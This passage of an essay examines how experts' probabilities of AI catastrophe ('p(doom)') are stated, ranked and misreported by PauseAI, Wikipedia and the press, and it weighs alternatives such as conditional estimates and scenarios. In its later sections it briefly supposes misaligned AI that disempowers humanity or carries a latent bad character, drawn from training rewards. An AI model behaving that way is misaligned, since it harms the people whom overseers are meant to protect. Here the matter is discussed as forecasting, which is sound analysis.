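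But the second term can also favour rounding. If the true probability is 12.5 percent and a forecaster's numbers vary at random between 5 and 20, her average squared error is 0.15²/12, or about 0.002. Replacing every number with the midpoint removes that error. Whether precision helps therefore depends on whether a forecaster's distinctions reflect knowledge or noise. Friedman and colleagues could test this because they knew how the events had turned out. Nobody can run that test for AI catastrophe, so their result doesn't show that a researcher's choice of 12 percent rather than 6 conveys any information.

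"Very unlikely" isn't necessarily as useful as a number, partly because the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the true chance of extinction is 0.001 percent, forecasting 1 percent worsens the expected score by only about 0.0001. For eight billion people, however, the expected deaths rise from 80,000 to 80 million. A verbal category that covers both probabilities barely worsens the score, but it omits information that matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

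The other reason is that Friedman and colleagues rounded to categories with fixed boundaries and then treated each category as a number. A podcast listener who hears "serious" has no such boundaries. If Kent meant 65 percent by "serious possibility" and a reader took it to mean 30, the squared error would be 0.35², or about 0.12, nearly thirty times the squared error from rounding 6 percent to 12.5. So most of the damage in Kent's case came from using an undefined phrase, and an agreed scale would have prevented it even if his own number was little better than a guess.

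In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Raemon draws a similar conclusion about AI risk. He thinks it is useless to state a p(doom) more precisely than one's calibration supports, and that most people should say something like "somewhere between X and Y percent" instead of a single figure. But he prefers such a range to words like "probably" or "very unlikely", because people mean different things by those words and a common unit helps avoid misunderstandings.

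A range can still be ambiguous, but a listener who hears "5 to 30 percent" can compare both ends with the level of risk at which he would want a precaution. If he hears only that the risk is "serious", he has to ask for a number first.

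## How are ranges, refusals and words reported?

Most people who come across these answers have never heard the interviews. They have seen a number beside a name in a list, and the list's compiler had to fit whatever the person said into a column of percentages.

### Holden Karnofsky's 50 percent

In August 2022 Karnofsky said he found other people's estimates of the chance of AI takeover reasonable if they were between 10 and 90 percent, but for years afterwards lists gave his own p(doom) as 50 percent.

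The 50 percent figure appears in Scott Alexander's March 2023 blog post, which lists estimates from people who worry about AI to show how much those estimates differ. Alexander wrote that Karnofsky, "on a somewhat related question, gives 50%". The figure most likely comes from the 2022 passage, since 50 is halfway between 10 and 90. But Karnofsky may have said 50 percent elsewhere in answer to a different question, which would also fit Alexander's wording.

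The number then appeared in the *List of p(doom) values* on the website of PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI probably took it from Alexander, because four other entries also match his post: 10 to 20 percent for Paul Christiano, 30 percent for the average safety researcher, 35 percent for the forecaster Eli Lifland and 33 percent for Alexander himself. In March 2024, Thomas's *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, in the British magazine The Spectator, printed figures from the list. It gave Karnofsky 50 percent without mentioning a related question.

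Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values then took the figure from Thomas's article, which an editor had consulted on 31 May 2025. A copy of the table from May 2025 or earlier did not list Karnofsky, but a copy from June listed him at 50 percent. The figure was still 50 in March 2026. By November the table gave 10 to 90 percent and cited Karnofsky's own essay. An editor had consulted the essay on 6 October, so the correction probably dates from that week.

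A reader checking the 50 percent figure in early 2026 could have found it in Alexander's post, on PauseAI's list, in The Spectator and on Wikipedia. Each of the last three seems to have copied the one before it, so they are probably not independent sources.

The corrected entry can still mislead, because "10–90%" beside Karnofsky's name looks like his own uncertainty. But a footnote now quotes the full passage, which shows what the two numbers meant.

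### Where a range goes in a ranking

PauseAI ranks its entries by size, so it has to give every answer a single position, even ranges such as Jan Leike's 10 to 90 percent and Emmett Shear's 5 to 50 percent. It doesn't explain how it chooses the position, but the rule is fairly clear from the lowest-to-highest order that Thomas reproduced.

| Entry | Figure | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 17.5% |
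| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 20% |
| Elon Musk | 20–30% | 25% |
| Emmett Shear | 5–50% | 27.5% |
| AI safety researchers (mean) | 30% | 30% |
| Scott Alexander | 33% | 33% |
| Eli Lifland | 35% | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | 50% |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% | 50% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 60% | 60% |

Sorting by the midpoints of the ranges reproduces the whole order, including the entries left out here. Sorting by the lower ends would have put Shear near the bottom, just above Yann LeCun, and sorting by the upper ends would have put Leike above Dan Hendrycks, whose figure was "more than 80". By midpoint, Shear ranks as slightly less worried than the average safety researcher, though his range is compatible with his being much more or much less worried.

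The same method seems to have given Geoffrey Hinton a position that matches nothing he said. By May 2026 PauseAI had noted beside his name that he had recently called good outcomes "kinda 50-50" and had earlier mentioned 10 percent. It placed him between the safety researchers and Shear, about where the average of 10 and 50 would fall. But if Hinton had changed his mind, the later figure was his current estimate, and if he was answering two different questions, the average is not an answer to either.

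Paul Christiano's position changed even more. In an older version of the list, he was just above Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, whose figure was 15 percent. Christiano's entry had a note that his risk rose to 50 percent "when you get to human-level AI". In the May 2026 version, he had moved past nine entries to just below Leike. In April 2023 he had given separate figures for different events, so a compiler could move him far up or down the list by choosing a different figure.

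In November 2024, PauseAI listed the lowest estimates first. It now lists the highest first, so Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky are at the top and LeCun is at the end. It has also added more familiar dangers for comparison, such as a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping, and Russian roulette. One pull of the trigger with one bullet in six chambers carries a risk of 16.7 percent, and Amodei is listed immediately above it, as his midpoint of 17.5 percent would require. The comparison is vivid, but it makes the two figures look like the same kind of number. The roulette risk can be calculated from the number of chambers, while Amodei's figure is a credence with no similar basis.

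PauseAI warns readers that people use different definitions and often don't specify a time period, but it can't rank an answer that has no number. Neither Demis Hassabis nor Sam Altman is on its list, although they run two of the companies that readers would most want to know about.

### Five versions of Wikipedia's table

Wikipedia's table converts Hassabis's and Altman's verbal answers to ">0%". Footnotes in the November 2026 version quote some of the original wording ("worth researching really carefully" for Hassabis, "big enough to take seriously" for Altman), which is more informative than ">0%".

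Copies of the table from different months make it possible to follow what editors did with several difficult answers.

| Person | May 2025 or earlier | June 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | not listed | >50% | not listed | >0% | >0% |
| Bengio | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Hassabis | >0% | >0% | >0% | >0% | >0% |
| Hinton | 10% to >50% | >50% | 10–20% and >50%, labelled | same | same |
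| Karnofsky | not listed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10–90% |

The entry listing Altman's estimate as "more than 50 percent" was based on a remark CNN quoted in 2016, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". An editor evidently took "most likely" to mean more than half. People usually quote the remark with its ending, that there would be great companies in the meantime, which makes it hard to read as a forecast. The entry was gone by August 2025. A later entry for him cited an interview from that October and gave the lowest figure consistent with what he said.

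Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent" for a catastrophic outcome. He based this partly on a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human level within a decade and a greater than 50 percent chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity. Around the end of May 2025, an editor replaced the 20 in the table with 50. For at least nine months, the table gave one of the probabilities behind Bengio's estimate as the estimate itself, although the footnote beside it listed those probabilities correctly.

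The first version of Hinton's entry was a range he had never given. It combined a 10 percent estimate, for the next 30 years and only if nobody strongly regulates AI, with his impression of more than 50 percent from a different conversation. The second version kept only the higher figure. The third version, which has lasted, labels and lists both his own impression and the estimate he adjusted for other experts' views.

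Some answers given as percentages weren't probabilities of catastrophe. In June 2025 the table listed the computer scientist Richard Sutton at 0 percent. A note added by August explained that he didn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. His zero therefore reflected what he counted as "doom", and he could still have thought extinction quite likely. In March 2026 the table also listed Roko Mijic, a writer known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, at −60 to −50 percent. A probability can't be negative, but he may have meant that AI would prevent more catastrophes than it caused, which is a real position but not a probability of catastrophe. Both entries had been removed by November.

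### A date column with the wrong dates

Between March and November 2026, Wikipedia's editors added a column of dates. This was a good idea because a p(doom) from before ChatGPT and one from last month rest on very different evidence, but several of the dates are wrong.

The table dates Shane Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" to 23 May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the interview. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote it in 2011. Anyone who trusts the table will think his range was still this wide after more than a decade of progress, when he may have narrowed it long ago.

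Leike's range is dated 12 July 2023, but the entries for Hendrycks and Booch, which come from the same Fast Company article, are dated 7 December. The July date is probably a misreading of 12/07.

Amodei's entry has a subtler fault. His range of 10 to 25 percent goes back to October 2023, but the table now dates it to September 2025 and cites an Axios article from that month whose headline gives only 25 percent. If he meant 25 percent as his estimate, the range is out of date. If he or the headline was only repeating the top of the range, the range is right but the table is wrong about when he first gave it. The table also misdates the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent, which it lists under October 2023 although it comes from his 2020 book, *The Precipice*.

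AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a draft that the research project last edited in December 2023, avoids most of these problems. Its table has columns for exactly what each person was estimating, the year, and whether the figure is that person's latest. The table dates Ord's estimate to 2020 and lists it as being for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120.

The extra columns also allow one person to have several rows. In 2019, Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, gave three ranges for the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm: 60 to 70 percent without any AI safety work, 30 to 40 percent with a typical amount, and 10 to 20 percent if that work went as well as it could. A list with one row per person would have to choose one range or print "10–70%". Either would leave out how much he expected the work to help, which is the most useful part of his answer.

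Even this table omits the caveats that came with many of its estimates. AI Impacts notes above it that many of the people listed, including Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and Nate Soares, described their probabilities as quick, unfinished or liable to vary from day to day. The table gives Grace's probability as 0.19 and Soares's as 0.77. Readers who skip the introduction could mistake the two decimal places for a sign of careful measurement.

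### What newspapers kept

The earliest press reports handled ranges rather well. In *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*, published by The New York Times on 6 December 2023, Kevin Roose gave both ends of Shear's and Amodei's ranges. He also included the 30-year period and the condition about regulation attached to Hinton's 10 percent. Fast Company, almost certainly a day later, gave both of Leike's numbers and mentioned that Hendrycks's estimate had been about 20 percent two years before.

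Journalists tend to lose detail when they summarise estimates. Thomas kept both ends of every range in his list and even included Christiano's condition. He then excluded LeCun as unreliable and described the rest as running "from around 10 per cent to over 99 per cent", although Shear's range, a few lines above, starts at 5 per cent. Thomas also wrote that AI's creators believed it had "a serious chance" of annihilating humankind, returning to the kind of wording that numbers were supposed to replace.

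In September 2026 the most widely reported answer was Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" within the next decade. CNBC's headline the following day included "more than 10%" but not the decade. The L.A. Times reported a "10% chance", which turned his minimum into an estimate, and other reports shortened his ten years or left out the number. Christiano had the opposite experience from Karnofsky. Axios quoted him without his endnote, so he appeared in the press to have used only words, although he had given two numbers.

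Reporters seldom presented the upper end of a range as the whole answer. They more often left out the time period or the condition attached to an estimate, which probably misled readers more, because anyone can see that "10 to 25 percent" is imprecise but readers can't tell that a date is missing.

Refusals fared worst, because a person who has only ever declined to give an estimate leaves a reporter with nothing to list, and is usually left out. Axios' list did include LeCun's remark that any guess would be a wild one, while Wikipedia lists him at less than 0.01 percent, from 2024. Both accurately report what he said, but someone who read only the first would think him less sure than someone who read only the second.

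### The people who aren't in the average

Refusals can distort a published average, and it's possible to work out by how much. Suppose a journalist asks ten researchers for their p(doom). Six give numbers that average 40 percent, and four refuse. If r is what the four privately believe on average, the average for all ten is

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × r.

If the four refused because they found the idea far-fetched, and would have averaged 5 percent, the true average is 26. If they refused because they were frightened and didn't want to say so, and would have averaged 70, it is 52. Without knowing anything about them, the journalist can conclude only that the average lies between 24 and 64 percent. (Some of the four may have no private number at all, in which case there isn't a true average to find.)

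A journalist who reports only "average 40 percent" leaves out how many people answered and how many declined. Writing "six answered, averaging 40 percent, and four declined" takes a few more words but lets readers judge the figure for themselves, especially if the journalist also explains why the four declined.

According to the title of a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, p(doom) "ranges from 10% to 99%". The post's writer had built a search tool covering 392 episodes of podcasts such as 80,000 Hours. The highest estimate came from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had said 90 to 99 percent. The philosopher William MacAskill was at the low end with 10 to 20 percent, which the post described as among the lowest estimates in "serious circles".

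Readers voted the post down, and when the writer asked why, one of them suggested that the range of "10% to 99%" excluded people who give lower numbers or refuse to give one. The phrase about serious circles also implied that such people weren't serious. The same reader thought there was a huge selection bias, because people who appear on AI safety podcasts or use the expression "p(doom)" tend to be more worried than people who don't, and the writer agreed. LeCun and others who reject the whole framing rarely go on these shows, and when they do, they dispute the premise instead of giving a figure, so the range was accurate only for the podcasts.

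The post also almost certainly got Daniel Kokotajlo's answer wrong. It put him at around 20 percent, along with Alexander, but he said 70 to 80 percent in April 2025, the month the two of them published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. MacAskill himself is at 3 percent in Alexander's 2023 list and at 1 to 10 percent in Wikipedia's table. He may have answered different questions or changed his mind, but none of the three lists shows which.

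Survey results can also hide refusals to give a probability. AI Impacts counted 738 responses to its 2022 survey of AI researchers, some of them partial, and calculated the results for each question from the people who answered it. The results therefore don't distinguish a researcher who skipped the question about extinction because she thought no number could be justified from one who ran out of time. An option such as "I don't think a probability is meaningful here" would separate them.

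People who never open the survey are a bigger problem. Only about a tenth of those contacted took part in the December 2024 survey, and their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 18 percent. If the rest would have averaged 5 percent, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 6 percent; if they would have averaged 30 percent, it would be about 29. Most of them presumably ignored the invitation because they were busy, which has little to do with their views on AI. The error may therefore be small, but we can't confirm that from the 18 percent alone.

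Answers can also be lost when people must agree to have them published. Before a summit on existential risk in 2026, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. The published median was 25 percent and the mean 34, but these covered only the 59 people who had agreed to share their answers. Of those, 48 answered an optional question about the arrival of general AI, and the published average left out the other eleven. The organisers printed the number of replies beside that average, which most lists do not do.

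### How readers fill in a range

Even if an editor correctly prints "Emmett Shear, 5 to 50 percent", readers still have to decide how to interpret the range.

In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory showed people numerical ranges and asked how likely the different values inside them were. Some people thought the middle values were most likely, as in a bell curve, while others thought all the values were about equally likely. People who were good with numbers were more likely to assume a bell curve. It made little difference whether the range was for an outcome, such as a quantity, or for a probability, so the findings should apply to p(doom) as well.

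People interpreted a range more consistently when the researchers added a best estimate or a simple picture of the distribution. With the best estimate, more people saw the middle values as the most likely. Most p(doom) lists include neither. PauseAI does the opposite of what would help, since it uses midpoints to rank people without telling readers that anyone has chosen a most likely value.

A later paper, *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory, Peters and Hartman, 2017), found that people tended to think the values in a range that suited their existing attitudes were the more likely ones. They had more freedom to do this when the range did not indicate which values were most probable.

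A simple calculation shows how much this could matter for AI. A sceptic might read "10 to 90 percent" as most likely to be 10, with the likelihood falling steadily to zero at 90. The average of that distribution is (10 + 10 + 90)/3, or about 37 percent. A worried reader who starts from the other end gets (10 + 90 + 90)/3, or about 63 percent. They have read the same entry, but their averages are 27 points apart, and each believes that an expert roughly agrees with them. For Shear's 5 to 50 percent, the averages are 20 and 35 percent, which are closer because a narrower range leaves less room for readers to find their own view in it.

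The experiments concerned ranges in which some values were more likely than others, and a best estimate or a picture could show which. Leike might be able to supply either for his range. Karnofsky gave limits on what is reasonable, and Aaronson gave answers for different definitions of doom, so it would be a mistake to draw a curve for either of them.

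## What can be stated instead of one number?

A single p(doom) combines someone's views on the technology, on how governments and companies will behave, and on the quality of the evidence. Researchers have tried several ways of stating these views separately. All take longer than giving a number, and most leave out something the number included.

### Separate conditional probabilities

Ruth and Omar, two invented researchers, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 24 percent. Both give an 80 percent chance that somebody will build superintelligence and assume there is no risk if nobody does, but they disagree about precautions.

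| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if somebody builds it with present methods | 50% | 30% |
| Catastrophe if somebody builds it with strong precautions | 10% | 30% |
| Total risk with present methods | 40% | 24% |
| Total risk with strong precautions | 8% | 24% |

Ruth puts the risk at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) without strong precautions and 8 percent (0.8 × 0.1) with them. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, so her overall figure is 24 percent. Omar's figure is 24 percent in both cases because he thinks precautions would be useless. Ruth thinks strong precautions would lower the risk by 32 percentage points, but someone who heard only the overall figures would expect her and Omar to vote the same way on a safety law.

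In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Raemon makes a similar split, suggesting that people be asked separately how likely catastrophe is if superintelligence is built with present techniques. That figure depends on how hard the problem is, while the overall one also depends on how competently people deal with it. A reader objected that techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so the figure for present techniques may be much too high as a forecast, and people will quote it as one anyway. They probably will, but giving both figures together makes that mistake harder to make.

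Speakers often give one half of the comparison only in words. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to AI risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They write that a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert this, but don't estimate how much risk would remain. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if we build AI as fast and as easily as we can. According to the lectures' introduction, he thinks the risk is still "exceptionally high" with realistic policies. Those policies would lower the risk by about 10 percentage points if that means 40 percent, and by about 40 points if it means 10 percent.

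Conditional probabilities can also mislead when they are correct. People in hospital are more likely to die this month than people at home, mostly because they were already ill. Governments may likewise impose precautions on AI mainly when they see that something is wrong.

Suppose it is equally likely that superintelligence is hard or easy to make safe. Precautions halve the risk in both cases, from 80 to 40 percent if it is hard and from 4 to 2 percent if it is easy. Governments impose them nine times out of ten in the hard case and one time out of ten in the easy one. Then

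p(catastrophe | precautions) = 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 36%,

p(catastrophe | no precautions) = 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.04 ≈ 12%.

Precautions appear to triple the risk, although they halve it in both cases. A government deciding whether to impose precautions needs to know what the risk would be if it imposed them before finding out which case it was in. The risk would then be 21 percent with precautions and 42 percent without. Ruth's 10 and 50 percent are useful to a government only if she means them as estimates of this kind, and she should say so.

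### The minimum policy that would prevent extinction

Yudkowsky suggested that people ask one another for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction, instead of trading p(doom)s. Raemon liked the question, provided that "nothing" was an acceptable answer, but found it harder to answer than p(doom).

One reader of the post did answer it. He expects superintelligence to follow soon after general AI and thinks nobody can reliably align it. If general AI requires models far larger than today's, he would want a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between the United States and China. If somebody could build general AI for less than $50 million using ideas that fit into a few papers, he thinks possibly no policy would be enough. Nobody could have learned from a p(doom) of 70 percent that he sees technical safety work as hopeless, or that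 his hopes depend on the price of a training run.

Other readers found the question poorly worded. One asked whose policy the question referred to, since a United Nations treaty, an American regulation and a change of mind among AI company leaders are very different. Another pointed out that a policy that is both necessary and sufficient may not exist. If either of two policies would work, neither is necessary. Asking for a minimal sufficient policy avoids that problem, and a package of measures can count as one policy.

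A more serious objection is that no policy removes all the risk, so asking for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction requires saying what level of risk counts as preventing it. One reader thought this was pedantic, because someone told to fix a door by replacing the hinge doesn't complain that the new hinge might not work. Another replied that doors are much easier than the future, and asked what minimum policy someone in 1920 should have named to prevent Germany from invading France.

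The minimum policy Ruth should name depends on how low the risk must be to count as "prevented". She puts the total risk at 40 percent with present methods and 8 percent with strong precautions. Suppose she would put it at 1 percent under a worldwide halt, because somebody might still build superintelligence in secret. If "prevent" means getting the risk below 50 percent, her minimum policy is to do nothing. If it means below 10 percent, she needs strong precautions, and if it means below 5 percent, she needs a worldwide halt. Someone who hears her call for a halt can't tell whether she thinks AI is extremely dangerous or is unwilling to accept much risk. Readers of the post didn't know which level Yudkowsky had in mind either. One guessed that he meant a risk no higher than that of nuclear war, while another remembered him saying that he would accept any solution that brought the chance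 of doom down to 50 percent.

The question also presupposes that AI is the danger and that policy should restrain it. Someone who worries more about engineered pandemics, and thinks AI would help prevent them, might want governments to speed AI up. One critic thought the question was no closer to people's reasons than p(doom) is, because the policy a person favours also follows from how they expect AI to develop.

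Still, talking about policies can help people who are stuck in an argument. A reader described a fruitless argument about the value of free speech that ended quickly once he listed the rules he wanted for social media, because the other man wanted them too. For AI, the question should specify who would carry out the policy and how much risk may remain, such as "What could the American and Chinese governments do that would bring the risk below 5 percent?"

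### Saying which way a risk has moved

Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 in *The Precipice* (2020). In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he went through what had changed since. He didn't give new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had moved that far. Instead he said which way the risks had moved. The risk from climate change was down and the risk from nuclear war was up, while pandemics and AI had changed a great deal with no clear overall direction.

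Saying whether the risk has risen or fallen tells a listener more than repeating the old figures would. An estimate of "1 in 10", rounded to the nearest factor of ten, covers everything from about 1 in 32 to about 1 in 3, so the risk could triple without changing the estimate.

Ord also distinguished between changing a risk and learning more about it. Efforts to cut emissions had made extreme warming less likely. Scientists had also found that the climate was less likely to be extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide than they had feared, which lowered the estimated risk even though the climate's actual sensitivity had not changed.

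The distinction matters for AI because people might credit a lower risk to the wrong cause. In 2025, when 80,000 Hours asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down, he replied, "I'm not sure." He thought the world had been lucky that the easiest way to build capable AI was to train it on human writing, which contains a lot of information about human values. He believed such accidents had affected our safety more than any deliberate attempt to steer the technology. He also worried that companies would cut corners to win the AI race.

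Stating only whether the risk has risen or fallen leaves out where it started. Someone who puts it at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent can agree that it has risen, but a government can't tell from their agreement whether it has passed the threshold for a precaution. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" has the same weakness, though Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company gave recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason.

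In early 2024, Evan Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would become a catastrophic problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, he gave the size as well as the direction of the changes in his estimates.

| Source of misalignment | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
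| Rewards that bring out a bad character already latent in the model | 10–15% | no new figure |
| Rewards for influencing the world over long periods, as in running a company | 20–25% | no new figure |

If the three dangers are independent, Hubinger's revision lowered the chance that at least one becomes catastrophic from 32–43 percent to 29–39 percent. Two years of fairly well-behaved models had reassured him only about the smallest of the three, but someone who heard only that the total had dropped by three or four points might think he was slightly reassured about all of them. He still worries most about the last one, because companies had done so little training of that kind that nobody had yet seen whether it goes wrong.

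### Scenarios without weights

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios instead of a probability. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

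Anthropic also says what it would do in each scenario. In the optimistic one it might concentrate on problems such as misuse and shifts in power. In the intermediate one it would try to find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic one it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and try to persuade the world to stop. A listener can't learn from a p(doom) of 30 percent how a company would respond if the problem turned out to be easier or harder than it hoped.

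But Anthropic gave the scenarios no probabilities. When a LessWrong reader asked for them, one of the company's researchers declined to give official ones, but said the staff's views averaged out to something close to an even spread. He added that a one in three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying.

The overall risk depends heavily on the weights given to the scenarios. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent in the optimistic scenario, 20 percent in the intermediate one and 90 percent in the pessimistic one, equal weights give an overall risk of 37 percent. Weights of 60, 35 and 5 percent give about 12 percent, and a company that believed either figure could have written the same essay.

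A critic on LessWrong complained that this let Anthropic justify building larger models against any objection, by pointing to a different scenario each time. The complaint would be weaker if the company had said in advance what evidence would make it change course. That is hard because, as Anthropic warns, the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If good behaviour by today's models is equally likely in both, seeing it shouldn't change their relative odds.

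Anthropic's scenarios also cover only how hard it is to make AI safe. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* divides most fears of extinction into loss of control and deliberate misuse, such as using AI to create deadly viruses. A person could firmly believe in the optimistic scenario and still have a high p(doom) because of misuse.

Anthropic still had the essay on its website in July 2026, but its formal assessments that year used ratings such as "low" and don't seem to include the three scenarios. Its researchers still use the underlying idea. Hubinger's document includes a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that ranks how hard alignment might be, from trivial, to as hard as building a steam engine, to as hard as the Apollo moon programme, to as hard as P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still very possible and is somewhat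 sceptical of the hardest level.

### A chart of several answers

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, has asked about AI risk in both short and long form. In 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, one about the danger from too little technical safety research and the other about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that 44 replied and added many caveats that the combined figures don't capture.

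Bensinger (2023), in *AI Views Snapshots*, offered a chart for people to fill in and post online, hoping to replace arguments about who was a "doomer" with more concrete claims. People give probabilities for about a dozen statements, many of them about AI that is better at science and engineering than the best human scientists. The statements cover whether such AI will exist by 2035 or by 2100, whether it will be able to disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival, whether it will do so in that time, and whether governments will handle the risk reasonably. People can also mark which probabilities they think a reasonable, informed person might hold, so someone like Karnofsky could have given his own estimate and his 10 to 90 percent range separately.

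Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, posted a chart to say that such AI would be able to disempower humanity but wouldn't do it. Many people with a low p(doom) think AI will never be that powerful. Tang could have given the same number as they do, but evidence that AI was becoming more powerful would give Tang much less reason to change it than it would give them.

Tang also said that AI better than the best scientists would exist by 2035 but not by 2100. When another user asked about the apparent contradiction, Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much by 2100 that AI would no longer be ahead of them. The chart revealed an unusual belief that asking for a p(doom) would not have.

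Splitting the question also creates ambiguities. One statement was that the first such AI would disempower humanity within three months. A user pointed out that this combined how fast AI would gain power with whether its goals would be bad, and asked whether a friendly AI that took over and created a pleasant world would count.

Bensinger put his own completed chart behind a link and warned readers that seeing it before filling in theirs might anchor them. Few people who state a p(doom) in public take that precaution. Raemon thought the chart was too complex to be useful except as an occasional survey, and another reader pointed out that a p(doom) is short enough for a tweet or a shouted conversation at a party.

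### Rating the evidence separately

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately from the likelihood it assigns to an outcome. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2010) tells scientists to judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They combine the two judgments into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high".

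The IPCC gives ranges for one of its most important estimates, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. As Ord explains, it used to say that this was "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, meaning a two-thirds chance, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5°C. *Climate Change 2021* narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. It also gave a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper one. Readers could see from this that scientists might still have to revise the upper limit, which matters most to anyone worried about disaster.

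Evidence about AI catastrophe is limited and agreement is low, so confidence would be low or very low. The IPCC guidance normally reserves probabilities for high-confidence findings. For weaker evidence, it advises authors to give only what they can support, which may be a range, an order of magnitude, or just the direction of change. An author who followed the guidance strictly would therefore decline to give a p(doom) and explain why, much as Ord did when he gave only directions.

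Researchers who do give a probability can still use the confidence rating, but listeners may mistake "low confidence" for "low probability". *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. The rating also has no unit, so one researcher's "low" may be another's "medium". It is clearer to say how far the estimate might move, for example after a year of good research.

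### One view written four ways

Ruth thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is 8 percent with precautions and 40 percent without them. She could tell an interviewer, "Between 8 and 40 percent," which is quick and accurate, but her listener would probably think she was unsure about the technology. The midpoint, 24 percent, is her overall estimate only because she thinks the two cases are equally likely.

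Someone asked for a probability could refuse: "I won't give you one number, because it would mostly be a guess about what governments will do. I think strong precautions would reduce the risk by 80 percent." The listener learns what the speaker wants done and why, but not how urgent it is, because the claim would be equally true if precautions lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

She could give conditional probabilities: "I think there's an 80 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence this century. If they use present methods, I'd put the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control at 50 percent. If governments made them take strong precautions, I'd put it at 10 percent. That makes the overall chance 40 percent or 8 percent, depending on whether governments act." This is the most useful version for a government, but it doesn't show how much she trusts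 the numbers, and a reporter in a hurry will print only the 40 percent figure.

Or she could give a likelihood and rate the evidence: "I'd say about 24 percent this century, but I'm not confident in that, because all our evidence comes from much weaker systems and the experts disagree. A year of good research could take me down to 10 or up to 45." The listener then knows how firmly she holds her estimate, but not that she thinks precautions would work. Omar, who thinks they are useless, could have given the same answer.
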